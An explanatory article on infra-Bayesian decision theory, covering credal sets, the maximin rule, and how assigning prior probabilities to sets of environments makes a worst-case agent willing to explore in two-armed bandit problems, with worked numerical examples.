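# How infra-Bayesian agents explore: a prior over sets of environments

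## Environments, credal sets and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe in full. It is a variant of Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world and acts to do well on average. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to partial descriptions, each of which specifies some features of the world and leaves the others open. Under each description, the agent judges a plan by the worst result that the description allows. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, set out the theory in August 2020 in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

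An agent explores when it takes an action at least partly for the information it will bring. Ordinary Bayesian agents naturally explore, but a pessimistic agent has an obvious reason not to. Whether an infra-Bayesian agent explores depends on how it combines probabilities with pessimism.

### Why an ordinary Bayesian agent experiments

An agent acts, receives an observation, and acts again. The record of actions and observations so far is the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after any history. Each observation carries a reward, a number for how good it is from the agent's point of view. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore the policy's expected total reward in that environment.

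One way to keep the total reward finite is to stop after a fixed number of rounds T, called the horizon. Another is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t rounds from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 values rewards in the distant future almost as much as rewards in the present.

Take a game with two slot machines and T rounds, in each of which the agent plays one machine. Machine S pays 0.5 every time. Machine R pays some amount between 0 and 1 that the agent does not know. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it considers possible, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. Suppose its prior gives a probability of 0.2 to "R pays 0.9 every round" and 0.8 to "R pays 0.1 every round". A single play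 of R then brings 0.26 on average, which is 0.24 less than S would have paid. But one play also settles which kind of machine R is. With probability 0.2 the agent goes on to earn an extra 0.4 in every remaining round. Otherwise it returns to S and loses nothing more. The net expected gain from the test is

0.08 × (T − 1) − 0.24,

which is positive as soon as the game lasts more than four rounds. Over 100 rounds the test lifts the expected total from 50 to 57.68. With a discount and no fixed end, the test pays whenever γ is above 0.75.

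This agent explores without built-in curiosity because it compares whole policies. One of them is "try R once, then keep the better machine", which loses some reward early but gains more later by letting the agent make a better choice.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The calculation depends on the list of environments, which may omit the true one. For example, if R yields 0.9 for ten rounds and then nothing, neither environment on the list is true. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains that in this case, by a theorem on the merging of opinions, the agent's forecasts come to match the true probabilities of what happens under the policy it follows. The forecasts need not match what would have happened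 under another policy, so an agent that never plays R can stay wrong about R even in a realizable problem.

Gelb also works through a case where realizability fails. An agent watches coin flips and assumes that one fixed bias governs them all, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads after h heads in n flips at (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. The forecast is much worse if the flips come in runs of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads. The agent has then seen 21 heads in 31 flips and puts the chance of another head at two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. More data does not help, because at the end of every later run the agent still gives a chance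 of about two thirds to the outcome it has just seen, and the next run, twice as long, consists entirely of the other outcome.

An agent has to compute with each of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself. The real world contains the agent and other things at least as complex, so the agent should expect none of its hypotheses to describe the world exactly. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, a forerunner of the theory, gives this as the main reason the realizable setting is often unrealistic. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy added that no one can give an agent a reliable forecast of its own next action if the agent may read the forecast and do the opposite.

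One reader of Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the obstacle. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both quantities are very hard to compute in general, but the agent can find out which function it is with a single query, by submitting a network in which every point connects to every other. The first function would return the number of points, and the second would return 1. Someone replied in the same thread, accepting the example but calling such cases rare and contrived, because it seems extremely implausible that anyone could specify a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent acting in the world at large, though realizability may well hold for an agent choosing between two slot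 machines.

### The even bits

Suppose an agent observes an endless sequence of bits in which every bit at an even position is 0, while the bits at odd positions follow no pattern that the agent can model. The rule for the even bits is simple and worth knowing, but it cannot be a Bayesian hypothesis by itself. Such a hypothesis is a probability distribution over entire sequences, so it must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and those will be wrong. Kosoy used a similar example in the interview, and said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because every hypothesis they hold is of low complexity.

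A Bayesian may still be able to learn the even bits. The best evidence comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. Its classic guarantee covers only data from a computable source. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which each even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. They proved that the predictor learns the even bits if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, but can fail without the rescaling. Learning can also be slow. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) showed that no fixed number bounds the rescaled predictor's summed error on such bits, even when they are always 0, although the sum of the squared errors stays bounded.

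These results apply to predictors that no computer can run, and to forecasting, where the predictor's actions don't affect what happens. An ordinary Bayesian agent that can't predict the odd bits is no longer guaranteed to predict the even bits well, because Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on all the bits together. A hypothesis that forecasts the even bits badly can gain weight by happening to fit the odd ones.

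### Credal sets

Infra-Bayesianism addresses this by allowing "the even bits are 0" as a hypothesis without specifying the odd bits. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over sequences that give probability 1 to a 0 at every even position. The set includes every possible distribution over the odd bits, and the agent treats no member as more likely than another.

A set of this kind is a credal set, which means a closed convex set of probability distributions. In the interview, Kosoy replaced the single probability of an event with an interval, for instance from 0.3 to 0.45. If the event is a coin landing heads, the credal set contains every distribution whose probability of heads lies in that interval. The set is closed because it includes the end points 0.3 and 0.45, and convex because any mixture of two members is also a member. Convexity is a reasonable requirement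 because an agent that cannot exclude a coin with bias 0.3 or one with bias 0.45 also cannot exclude that someone picks one of the two at random and tosses it.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that with only two outcomes every credal set is an interval. The even-bits hypothesis therefore gives an interval for the probability of a 1 at each position. This interval is the single point 0 at even positions and the whole range from 0 to 1 at odd positions. Kusum also proves that an idealized predictor with access to a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs ends up with forecasts inside the intervals whenever the intervals are computable and the true probabilities lie within them.

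Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the agent attaches no probabilities. It differs from low confidence. A Bayesian who is unsure about a coin might spread probability evenly over the biases from 0.3 to 0.45, and would then bet as if the chance of heads were the average, 0.375. An agent with Knightian uncertainty over the same interval has no average to bet on, because it assigns no probabilities to the biases.

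Sets can express quite subtle information. Kosoy's 2017 paper describes a sequence with three possible observations, each of which has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This constraint covers any process the agent observes through a faulty sensor that 30% of the time reports one of the three observations at random.

For an agent that acts, the members of the set are environments. One hypothesis about the two machines, which we call Promising, is that R pays between 0.8 and 1 in every round. It includes the environment where R always pays 0.8, others where the payments vary from round to round, and others where they depend on the agent's earlier plays by some rule the agent could never work out. From here on, a hypothesis means a whole set of such environments, treated as one unit.

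The hypothesis is true as long as the real environment is in the set. Kosoy called this setting "partially realizable". An agent can always meet this requirement by using the set of all environments, but then it knows nothing useful.

### The maximin rule

Expected reward needs one probability distribution, and a credal set holds many. So the agent needs another way to rank policies. Infra-Bayesianism uses the maximin rule. For a policy π and a hypothesis H, define

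guaranteed value of π under H = the lowest expected total reward of π in any environment in H.

An agent with the single hypothesis H follows a policy with the highest possible guaranteed value. It can help to imagine an opponent, nature, who knows the policy and picks the worst environment that H allows. Kosoy and Appel call this opponent Murphy. Nature is only a device for the calculation. If the actual environment is not adversarial, the agent will usually do better than the guaranteed value, which is a lower bound.

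Worst-case choice does not always make an agent cautious. Under Promising, playing R throughout guarantees 0.8 a round and playing S throughout guarantees 0.5, so the maximin agent plays R from the start. It is more cautious about betting on the coin. If a ticket pays 1 on heads, the agent will buy it below 0.3, sell it above 0.45, and do neither at prices in between. The Bayesian, who assigns heads a probability of 0.375, will trade at any price except 0.375.

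Gelb gives an example in which this caution helps. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a one-half chance of "yes", and a very good predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The other player may decline to bet on the answer, or may bet and win 1.1 if right and lose 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to whether he will be right, so he expects to make 0.05 per bet and accepts. But Omega knows Bob's answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right on both questions, which has a probability of one quarter, so he loses 0.475 per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, assigns the same probabilities to the answers but makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. For any bet she could make, some member of her set gives her an expected loss, so she declines. Bob could have done as well with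 a prior that gave enough weight to Omega's strategy, but he would have had to think of that strategy beforehand.

### What was old and what was new

Much of this predates Kosoy and Appel. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term credal set and that Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. In a second interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that the people who used these ideas were mostly decision theorists and economists. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, trace worst-case planning over sets of possible models to work on robust control from 2005.

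Kosoy describes the main novelty as connecting imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards. This meant working with long sequences of decisions, and with a rule for revising beliefs that does not lead the agent to abandon its earlier plans. It also meant asking which collections of hypotheses an agent can learn to act well under, and how much reward it must lose while learning. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) later proved bounds on this loss, called regret bounds, for games like the one with two machines, where each machine has its own fixed credal set of outcomes and the agent has to find out which. Having to learn the set is important because an agent that already knows it only has to plan.

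Aryal and colleagues, who wrote the first working implementation, showed this difficulty in an experiment. Their agent chose between two machines that pay either 1 or 0. The chance of a win was between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, and an unknown mechanism could reset both chances at every step. The agent represented all these possibilities as a single set. It always played the second machine because 0.4 is a better guarantee than 0.3, and even a long run of higher payments from the first would not have changed its choice. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because the mechanism might be baiting the agent. But if the chances were in fact steady at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would earn an average of 0.3 less per round than by playing the first machine. The Bayesian agent tested machine R because it assigned some probability to a good result. A set supplies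 no such probability, which leaves open whether an agent that assumes the worst can ever find it worthwhile to experiment.

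## When a plain worst-case agent refuses to explore

People who call worst-case reasoning over-cautious may mean that the agent won't give up any reward to learn something useful, or that a single dire possibility, however far-fetched, decides everything it does. These problems often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the other. An agent that bets once and then stops has nothing to learn, so it can only have the second problem. An agent can also have the first problem without the second, for example if it turns down a very promising test because it might lose a hundredth of a point.

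The statistician Leonard Savage raised both objections in 1951 against the minimax rule, which is the maximin rule stated for losses. He called it "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as if completely ignorant. The economist Charles Manski quotes the passage in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* and works through a case where this happens. The game with two slot machines is a simpler example.

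### The two-machine game

The game lasts T rounds. Machine S pays 0.5 a round. Machine R pays between 0 and 1, and the agent knows nothing else about it. The agent's hypothesis, which we call Open, contains every environment that fits this description, including those where R's payments change from round to round. A plain maximin agent puts all its uncertainty into one set, here Open, and applies the maximin rule to it.

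Playing S throughout earns 0.5T in every environment in Open, so it guarantees 0.5T. Now take any policy that sometimes plays R, and look at how it does in the environment where R always pays 0. If it plays R an average of N times there, its expected total is

0.5 × (T − N),

and its guaranteed value cannot be higher than this. So the policy guarantees less than 0.5T if N is above zero.

No policy can play R in the environments where R pays well and still keep N at zero in the bad one. Until the agent first plays R, it has only seen S pay 0.5, which happens in every environment in Open, so a policy that tries R in a good environment will also try it in the bad one. The plain maximin agent therefore never plays R.

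The agent still refuses to test R in a longer game. One test lowers the guaranteed total reward from 50 to at most 49.5 over 100 rounds, and from 500,000 to at most 499,999.5 over a million rounds. The Bayesian agent gained more from a test when the game was longer, but in the environment where R always gives a reward of 0, a test gains nothing however long the game is.

The agent refuses to try R even if R pays the same amount every round, so that one play would reveal all its future payments. The environment where R always pays 0 is still in the set, and the same argument applies. The agent also refuses when R is certain to pay something. If R pays between 0.49 and 1, a test risks 0.01 and could bring an extra 50 over 100 rounds, but the agent still plays S throughout. The agent can go back to S at any time, so its refusal is not caution about traps, which are actions whose bad consequences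 cannot be undone.

The objection about dire possibilities can take another form. If we add to Open an environment in which both machines always pay nothing, every policy has a guaranteed value of 0, so the maximin rule ranks all policies equally. The agent may then play S, play R, or alternate between them, and it has no reason to favor even the cautious option.

The agent also cannot act on a hunch that R is good. Every environment in Promising, where R yields between 0.8 and 1, is already in Open, so adding Promising to the set does not change it. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat Promising as a separate hypothesis with its own probability.

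### Ignoring free evidence

Testing R costs the agent some reward. In Manski's example the evidence is free, and the maximin rule still ignores it. A planner has to choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate could be anything. A trial gives the new treatment to some patients, and the planner decides in advance what to do after each possible result. If a is the old treatment's success rate and b is the new one's, the expected success rate of a plan is

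a + (b − a) × (the average share of people the plan gives the new treatment).

When b is below a, the second term is negative unless the plan never uses the new treatment. Suppose the old treatment works half the time, and the plan is to switch only if all ten patients in the trial recover. If the new treatment works 40% of the time, the chance of ten recoveries is about 1 in 10,000, so the plan lowers the expected success rate by about 0.00001. If it works 90% of the time, the chance is 35%, and the plan raises the expected success rate by 0.14. The maximin planner rejects the plan because of the possible 0.00001 loss and keeps the old treatment whatever the trial finds.

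*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that the maximin rule also keeps the status quo regardless of the data in a large class of problems where even unlimited data might not show which option is better. For example, a government might have to choose a policy using trials from other countries. A plan is dominated if some other plan does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The paper shows that no plan is dominated in this class of problems, so the government cannot narrow its choice by discarding dominated plans.

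Ignoring evidence is sometimes defensible. *When Ignorance is Bliss* considers an agent that knows how likely each outcome is and receives a signal, but doesn't know how the signal relates to the outcome. Suppose it rains on 70% of days and a stranger offers a daily forecast. Betting on rain every day wins 70% of the time, however good the forecasts are. Following the forecasts could win every time or never, so the maximin agent ignores them. This defence works for Open, because R's past payments have no known connection to its future ones, but not for Manski's planner, who knows exactly how the trial results depend on the new treatment's success rate.

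Savage's remedy was to apply the worst case to regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the actual environment. In the version of the game where R pays the same amount every round, an agent that never tries R can have a regret of 50 over 100 rounds, because R might pay 1. An agent that tries R once and keeps the better machine has a regret of at most 0.5. So an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret will test R. Manski reports that when every success rate is possible, a planner using this rule comes close to choosing the treatment with the better observed record.

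The regret rule is not a complete remedy. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives an example where an agent using the regret rule ignores relevant evidence and an agent using the ordinary minimax rule does not. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that the regret rule still does better. In some problems an ordinary minimax agent would value no experiment at all, whereas one can always devise a hypothetical experiment that a regret minimizer would value.

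Sadler adds that even a Bayesian would never give up anything to run certain relevant experiments. Suppose the Bayesian agent from the earlier example, which gives R a 0.2 chance of yielding a reward of 0.9 rather than 0.1, will play only once. R is the better choice only if the chance of 0.9 is above one half. A report that could raise this chance to 0.4 at most is relevant, but it can't change the decision, so it is worth nothing to the agent. So turning down information is not always a mistake. The plain maximin agent goes wrong because, given Open, it turns down every test of R that sacrifices any reward, however small the sacrifice and however long the game.

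### When the worst case favours a test

The maximin rule can also require exploration. Suppose one machine pays 0.9 every round and the other pays 0.1, and the agent does not know which is which. If it commits to one machine for 100 rounds, it is guaranteed only 10. If it tries one and switches when the payment is 0.1, the worst that can happen is that it starts with the bad machine and earns

0.1 + 99 × 0.9 = 89.2.

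The agent explores because exploring has the better worst case. It can do slightly better by tossing a coin to choose the first machine, which gives an expected total of 89.6 in both environments.

In this example every first play is a test, so the agent gives up no reward to learn. But it would also explore if it had to give some up. Suppose we add machine S, which pays 0.5 every round. Playing S would guarantee the agent 0.5 in the first round, but in any game of more than two rounds it does better to start with one of the unknown machines, which guarantees only 0.1 in that round.

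A maximin agent will explore even when it may fail several times first. Suppose one of ten unknown machines pays 0.9 every round and the rest pay nothing. In the worst case, the agent finds the good machine on its tenth try and earns 81.9 over 100 rounds. Playing S throughout would earn 50, so the agent searches.

A plain worst-case agent refuses to explore when it has a safe option and testing gains nothing in the worst environment. Suppose some policy earns at least v in every environment in the set, and the set includes an environment where no policy can earn more than v. Then v is the highest value any policy can guarantee. If every test loses something in that environment, a policy that tests there cannot guarantee v. In Open, v is 0.5T and the environment is the one where R always gives a reward of 0. The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested faced the same situation, which is why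 it never tried its first machine.

The agent does not need to be certain that a test will succeed. Go back to the game with only S and R, and suppose that R pays either 0.9 every round or 0.1 every round. The environments in the set differ in the probability p that R is the good kind, and p is at least q in all of them. Compared with playing S throughout, trying R once and keeping the better machine changes the expected total by

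0.4 × p × T − 0.4 × (1 − p).

This is lowest when p equals q, and it is still positive there if q is above 1/(T + 1). Over 100 rounds, the agent will explore if every environment gives R at least a 1% chance of being good. If q is zero, it won't explore however long the game is. So a plain maximin agent can accept very poor odds, as long as its set of environments keeps them above some limit greater than zero.

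### Bandit problems under ambiguity

Economists have studied the cases in between, where pessimism reduces exploration without always ending it. They call these games "bandit problems", the machines "arms", and Knightian uncertainty "ambiguity". An arm's Gittins index measures how attractive the arm is to an agent that can learn about it. The index is the sure payment per round that the agent would find as good as playing the arm with the option of switching to the payment later. When rewards are discounted and the arms are independent, a Bayesian does best by always playing the arm with the highest index.

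With the same 0.2 chance that R is good and a discount γ of 0.95, R's index is about 0.77. This is higher than the 0.26 that one play brings on average because the agent can keep playing R if it is good and drop it if it is bad. If the agent knows only that the chance is between 0.1 and 0.3, and assumes the worst, the index falls to about 0.65, so R is still worth trying when S pays 0.5. If the chance could be as low as zero, the index falls to 0.1 and the agent stays with S.

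*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) shows that a version of the index also works for agents that judge each plan by the worst prior in a set. The incentive to try an arm falls as that arm becomes more ambiguous and rises as the other arms become more ambiguous. Li suggests this might explain why people try new technologies and products less than they should.

Li points out in *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity* that risk usually has the opposite effect. A machine certain to pay 0.26 has an index of 0.26, while the risky machine with the same average has an index of 0.77. The risky machine's index is higher because the agent can stop playing it if it turns out to be bad.

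Li (2019) shows by a counterexample that an ambiguity-averse agent can be more reluctant to explore than a Bayesian who holds the most pessimistic prior in the set. The Bayesian can choose when to give up on an arm to suit that one prior, whereas the ambiguity-averse agent has to choose a single plan, which is then evaluated under whichever prior is worst for that plan.

*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) places the ambiguity in the reward noise instead. The agent assigns a single probability to the unknown arm being good, but does not know the distribution of the noise in its rewards. Nature chooses the noise to hurt the agent, but incurs a penalty for departing from a benchmark distribution. In a two-period example, the safe arm returns 1 and the unknown arm returns 0 or 2, plus noise that nature can set to average either −0.5 or 0.5. In the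 last period, the agent expects the noise to average −0.5, so it chooses the unknown arm only if the probability that it returns 2 is above 0.75. Without the noise, the threshold would be 0.5.

In the full model the agent also explores only above a threshold probability, which rises with its aversion to ambiguity. Nature's best choice has the same effect as a fixed deduction from the unknown arm's rate of return. If the aversion is strong enough, the deduction makes even a good arm worse than the safe one, and the agent stops exploring altogether. Pourbabaee also finds that the threshold rises when an expert provides unambiguous information about the arm. This may be partly because an agent that can learn from the expert has less need to learn by playing the arm.

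An agent that is reluctant to experiment may still pay a lot to be told the answer. Suppose one machine pays 0.9 and the other pays 0.1, the agent plays once, and it knows only that the left machine is the good one with probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent cannot toss a coin to choose, either machine guarantees it an expected payoff of only 0.34, so it would pay up to 0.56 to be told which machine is good. A Bayesian who thinks the chances are equal expects 0.5 and would pay only up to 0.4. If a safe machine is also available, the worst-case agent can instead be willing to pay less than the Bayesian. Li's dissertation likewise finds that the value of information does not steadily rise or fall as an agent becomes more averse to ambiguity.

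Anderson (2012) tested this combination on people, using six two-armed bandit problems. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, the arms either paid out or did not, and the subjects did not know the average payout. Anderson measured the subjects' Gittins indexes and how much they would pay to learn an arm's true average. Ambiguity aversion predicts indexes that are too low and payments that are too high, and Anderson found both.

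Earlier experiments had ruled out some other explanations. In Anderson (2001), *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, subjects explored too little even when experimenting cost nothing extra and the arms were equally risky once their averages were known. A second experiment tested whether people explore too little because they overvalue immediate rewards. That explanation also fit poorly, because the subjects' bias towards the present changed over time, whereas it is constant in the model.

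The evidence for ambiguity aversion is mixed, though. The subjects' errors changed with the length of the game but not with small changes in the mean and variance of the arms, which should matter if the subjects are averse to ambiguity. Anderson concludes that ambiguity aversion is a likely cause of the poor play, along with the mental shortcuts people use when a problem requires planning many steps ahead.

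## A prior over credal sets makes testing worthwhile

The plain maximin agent never tests machine R in the two-machine game. An infra-Bayesian agent may test it, because it can treat "R pays well" as a separate hypothesis with its own probability.

### The mixture rule

Suppose the agent has hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, with prior probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on that add up to one. Then

value of π = ζ₁ × (guaranteed value of π under H₁) + ζ₂ × (guaranteed value of π under H₂) + …

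and the agent follows a policy with the highest value. We call this average the mixture. In the 2021 interview on AXRP, Kosoy gave the same rule in words: take the minimum inside each convex set, and the expectation over the prior on hypotheses. She said that it "works just like Bayesianism", with a set of distributions wherever a Bayesian would have a single one.

The order of the steps matters. The agent first works out the policy's expected total reward in each environment, then finds the lowest total within each hypothesis, and finally averages these lowest totals, weighting each by the prior probability of its hypothesis.

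The agent takes the expectation within each environment before it takes the worst case across environments, so ordinary bad luck does not count as a worst case. Suppose a hypothesis contains one environment, in which R gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. R's guaranteed value is then 0.9 a round, although any single play might give nothing. Appel pointed out that an agent that applied the maximin rule to outcomes instead would devote all its efforts to avoiding the worst ones.

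The agent takes the minimum within each hypothesis before averaging over hypotheses, so nature chooses a separate environment for each one. If the agent instead considered only the lowest guaranteed value across all its hypotheses, the prior would make no difference, and a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could determine its choice.

The agent also applies the rule to whole policies before the first round. A policy specifies what the agent will do after each possible payment, so this calculation needs no rule for revising beliefs.

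*Proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra-Bayes learnability* proves that a best policy exists for agents with finitely many actions and observations. This needs proof because there are infinitely many policies, so for every policy there might be a slightly better one. The paper states the rule in terms of losses, so the agent minimizes the prior average of the highest expected loss under each hypothesis. If differences in the distant future have little effect on the loss, two policies that agree for long enough have almost the same average. The space of policies is also compact, which here means that any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. Together, these facts imply that at least one policy reaches the minimum.

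### The two machines again

Suppose the prior assigns probability p to Promising, the hypothesis that R gives a reward between 0.8 and 1 every round, and 1 − p to Open, under which R may give any reward between 0 and 1. The testing policy is to play R until it gives a reward below 0.8, then play S forever.

Under Promising, R never pays below 0.8, so the testing policy never leaves R and guarantees 0.8T. Under Open, the worst that can happen is that R pays 0 the first time. The agent then earns 0.5 in each of the other T − 1 rounds, for a total of 0.5T − 0.5. Nature can't do more damage by waiting, because the agent gains at least 0.3 over S in every round that R pays 0.8 or more, and then loses at most 0.5 once. So the testing policy has the value

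p × 0.8T + (1 − p) × (0.5T − 0.5).

Playing S throughout guarantees 0.5T under both hypotheses, so its value is 0.5T. The testing policy is better when

0.3 × p × T > 0.5 × (1 − p), or equivalently p > 5/(3T + 5).

This threshold is 14.3% for a game of 10 rounds, 1.6% for 100 rounds, and about one in 600,000 for a million rounds. Like the Bayesian and unlike the plain maximin agent, this agent becomes more willing to test R as the game gets longer. With discounted rewards and no fixed end, 1/(1 − γ) replaces T, so a γ of 0.95 gives a threshold of 7.7%.

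The following table compares three policies over 100 rounds when p is 0.1.

| Policy | Guaranteed under Promising | Guaranteed under Open | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S throughout | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| R throughout | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| R until it pays below 0.8, then S | 80 | 49.5 | 52.55 |

Playing R throughout does badly because it doesn't protect the agent against the bad environments in Open. The testing policy gives up half a point of what the agent could guarantee under Open, and in return guarantees 30 points more under Promising.

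No policy does better than 52.55 here. For any policy, let q be the probability that it plays R at least once in the environment where R always yields 0.8. This environment is in Promising. Each play of R there gains 0.3 over S, and the policy plays R at most T times, with probability q of playing it at all. Its guaranteed value under Promising is therefore at most 0.5T + 0.3qT.

Now suppose R pays 0 every time, as Open allows. As before, the agent can't tell the two environments apart until it plays R, so it again plays R at least once with probability q. Each play costs 0.5, so the policy's guaranteed value under Open is at most 0.5T − 0.5q. Combining the two limits, the value of the policy is at most

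0.5T + q × [0.3pT − 0.5(1 − p)].

If the bracket is positive, this limit is highest when q is 1, where it equals the value of the testing policy. With p at 0.1 and T at 100, the bracket is 3 − 0.45 = 2.55, which gives the 52.55 in the table. Some other policies match this value, but none exceeds it. If the bracket is negative, the agent does best by setting q to 0 and playing only S. The agent therefore never gains by tossing a coin to decide whether to test.

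### The same environments, a different choice

Promising is a subset of Open, so an agent with both hypotheses considers exactly the same environments as the plain maximin agent with Open alone, including the one where R always gives reward 0. Its behaviour differs only because it assigns some probability to Promising. One can also merge the two weighted hypotheses into a single set that gives each policy the same value as they do together, but that set is smaller than Open.

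The overlap also makes p a lower bound on the agent's probability that R always pays at least 0.8, rather than that probability itself. At most one of a Bayesian's distinct environments can be the real one, but Promising and Open are both true if R pays 0.9 every round. Because Open also allows environments where R always pays at least 0.8, setting p to 0.1 commits the agent only to a probability between 0.1 and 1.

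Under Open, the agent is still as pessimistic as before. If we replace Open with the hypothesis that R always gives a reward of 0, and leave p at 0.1, the testing policy still has a value of 52.55, S still has a value of 50, and the threshold does not move. Having no idea what reward R gives discourages this agent from testing exactly as much as being sure that the reward is 0. In this game, it makes the same decision about testing as a Bayesian who assigns a probability of 0.1 to R giving 0.8 every round and 0.9 to R giving 0 every round.

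The favourable hypothesis also has to guarantee that R pays more than 0.5, or the agent has no reason to test R. If Promising guaranteed only that R pays at least 0.6, the threshold over 100 rounds would rise from 1.6% to 4.8%. With a lower limit of 0.51, it would be 33%. The upper limit makes no difference, so a hypothesis under which R might pay 1 but might also pay 0.4 gives this agent no reason to prefer R to S.

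Appel described a form of this testing policy, with a bet in place of machine R, in reply to a reader who was unsure how such an agent would bet. In the reader's example, a fair coin determines the even bits of a sequence and another agent chooses the odd bits. The betting agent can't model the other agent exactly but suspects that it slightly favours 1. With only a hypothesis that leaves the odd bits completely open, the betting agent would never bet on them. Appel replied that it can also have a more informative hypothesis. It would then probably bet on the odd bits occasionally and stop if it kept losing. This policy wins if the odd bits are partly predictable, and it doesn't lose much if the other agent chooses them to make it lose.

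### Where the probabilities come from

It may seem odd that the agent can assign probabilities to hypotheses but not to the environments inside them. Someone asked Kosoy when an agent would be justified in having a probability distribution over such hypotheses instead of Knightian uncertainty.

Kosoy suggested starting from a prior that favours simple descriptions of the world but is too hard to compute with. The agent replaces each description with a coarser one that it can handle, which inherits the original's probability. For example, in one detailed description, R pays 0.8 plus an amount that depends on the weather in some complicated way, and the total never exceeds 1. An agent that can't model the weather could replace this with Promising. The real world need not match any of the detailed descriptions, as long as one of the coarser ones is true and useful.

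This explains how the hypotheses can get their probabilities, but the agent still has to choose how much detail to throw away. If it replaced the same description with Open, the probability would be unchanged, but the agent would no longer have its reason to play R.

Kosoy also gave a second justification, which does not treat the probabilities as beliefs about the world. The prior can be a way to make the agent do reasonably well under all or most of its hypotheses, with a lower standard for complicated ones, which are harder to learn. A policy's infra-regret under a hypothesis is the best value any policy can guarantee there minus the value this policy guarantees. Over 100 rounds, playing S throughout has an infra-regret of 30 under Promising and 0 under Open, while the testing policy has 0 under Promising and 0.5 under Open. With p at 0.1, the average infra-regret is 3 for playing S and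 0.45 for testing. The difference of 2.55 is the same as the testing policy's advantage over S in the table.

A low average also limits the infra-regret under each hypothesis. If the average is r, infra-regret under a hypothesis with probability ζ is at most r/ζ. The limit is looser for less probable hypotheses, so in effect the prior determines how much poor performance the agent will accept under each one.

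An agent that can't settle on a single prior can use a set of priors over its hypotheses, a generalization Kosoy allows. Suppose the agent knows only that p is between 0.05 and 0.2. The testing policy's value is lowest at p = 0.05, about 51.0 over 100 rounds, so the agent still tests R. If p could be zero, the agent would go back to playing S in every round.

### Hypotheses that drop out of the choice

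The mixture rule also changes how the agent responds to a dire possibility. For any two policies, the difference between their values is the sum, over all hypotheses, of

(probability of the hypothesis) × (difference between their guaranteed values under it).

A hypothesis that gives both policies the same guaranteed value adds nothing to this sum, however bad the hypothesis is, because the agent loses the same amount under either policy.

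A reader of the opening post by Kosoy and Appel described an agent playing slot machines while a meteor might smash through the ceiling and kill it at any time, and wanted the agent to be able to ignore the meteor. Appel replied that something like this already happens. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 95% to the game behaving as normal, and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including the meteor. In the worst case under the second hypothesis, the agent dies whichever machine it plays, so every action gets the same score there and the agent chooses as if the normal game were certain. Appel added that a "meteor of bliss", which makes everything wonderful for ever whatever the agent does, would not affect its choice either, for the same reason.

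In the earlier game, adding an environment in which both machines always pay nothing left the plain maximin agent with no reason to prefer any policy. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat this environment as a separate hypothesis. Suppose it assigns that hypothesis a probability of 0.05, Promising 0.1 and Open 0.85. Over 100 rounds, the testing policy is then worth 50.075 and playing S throughout is worth 47.5, so the agent still tests R.

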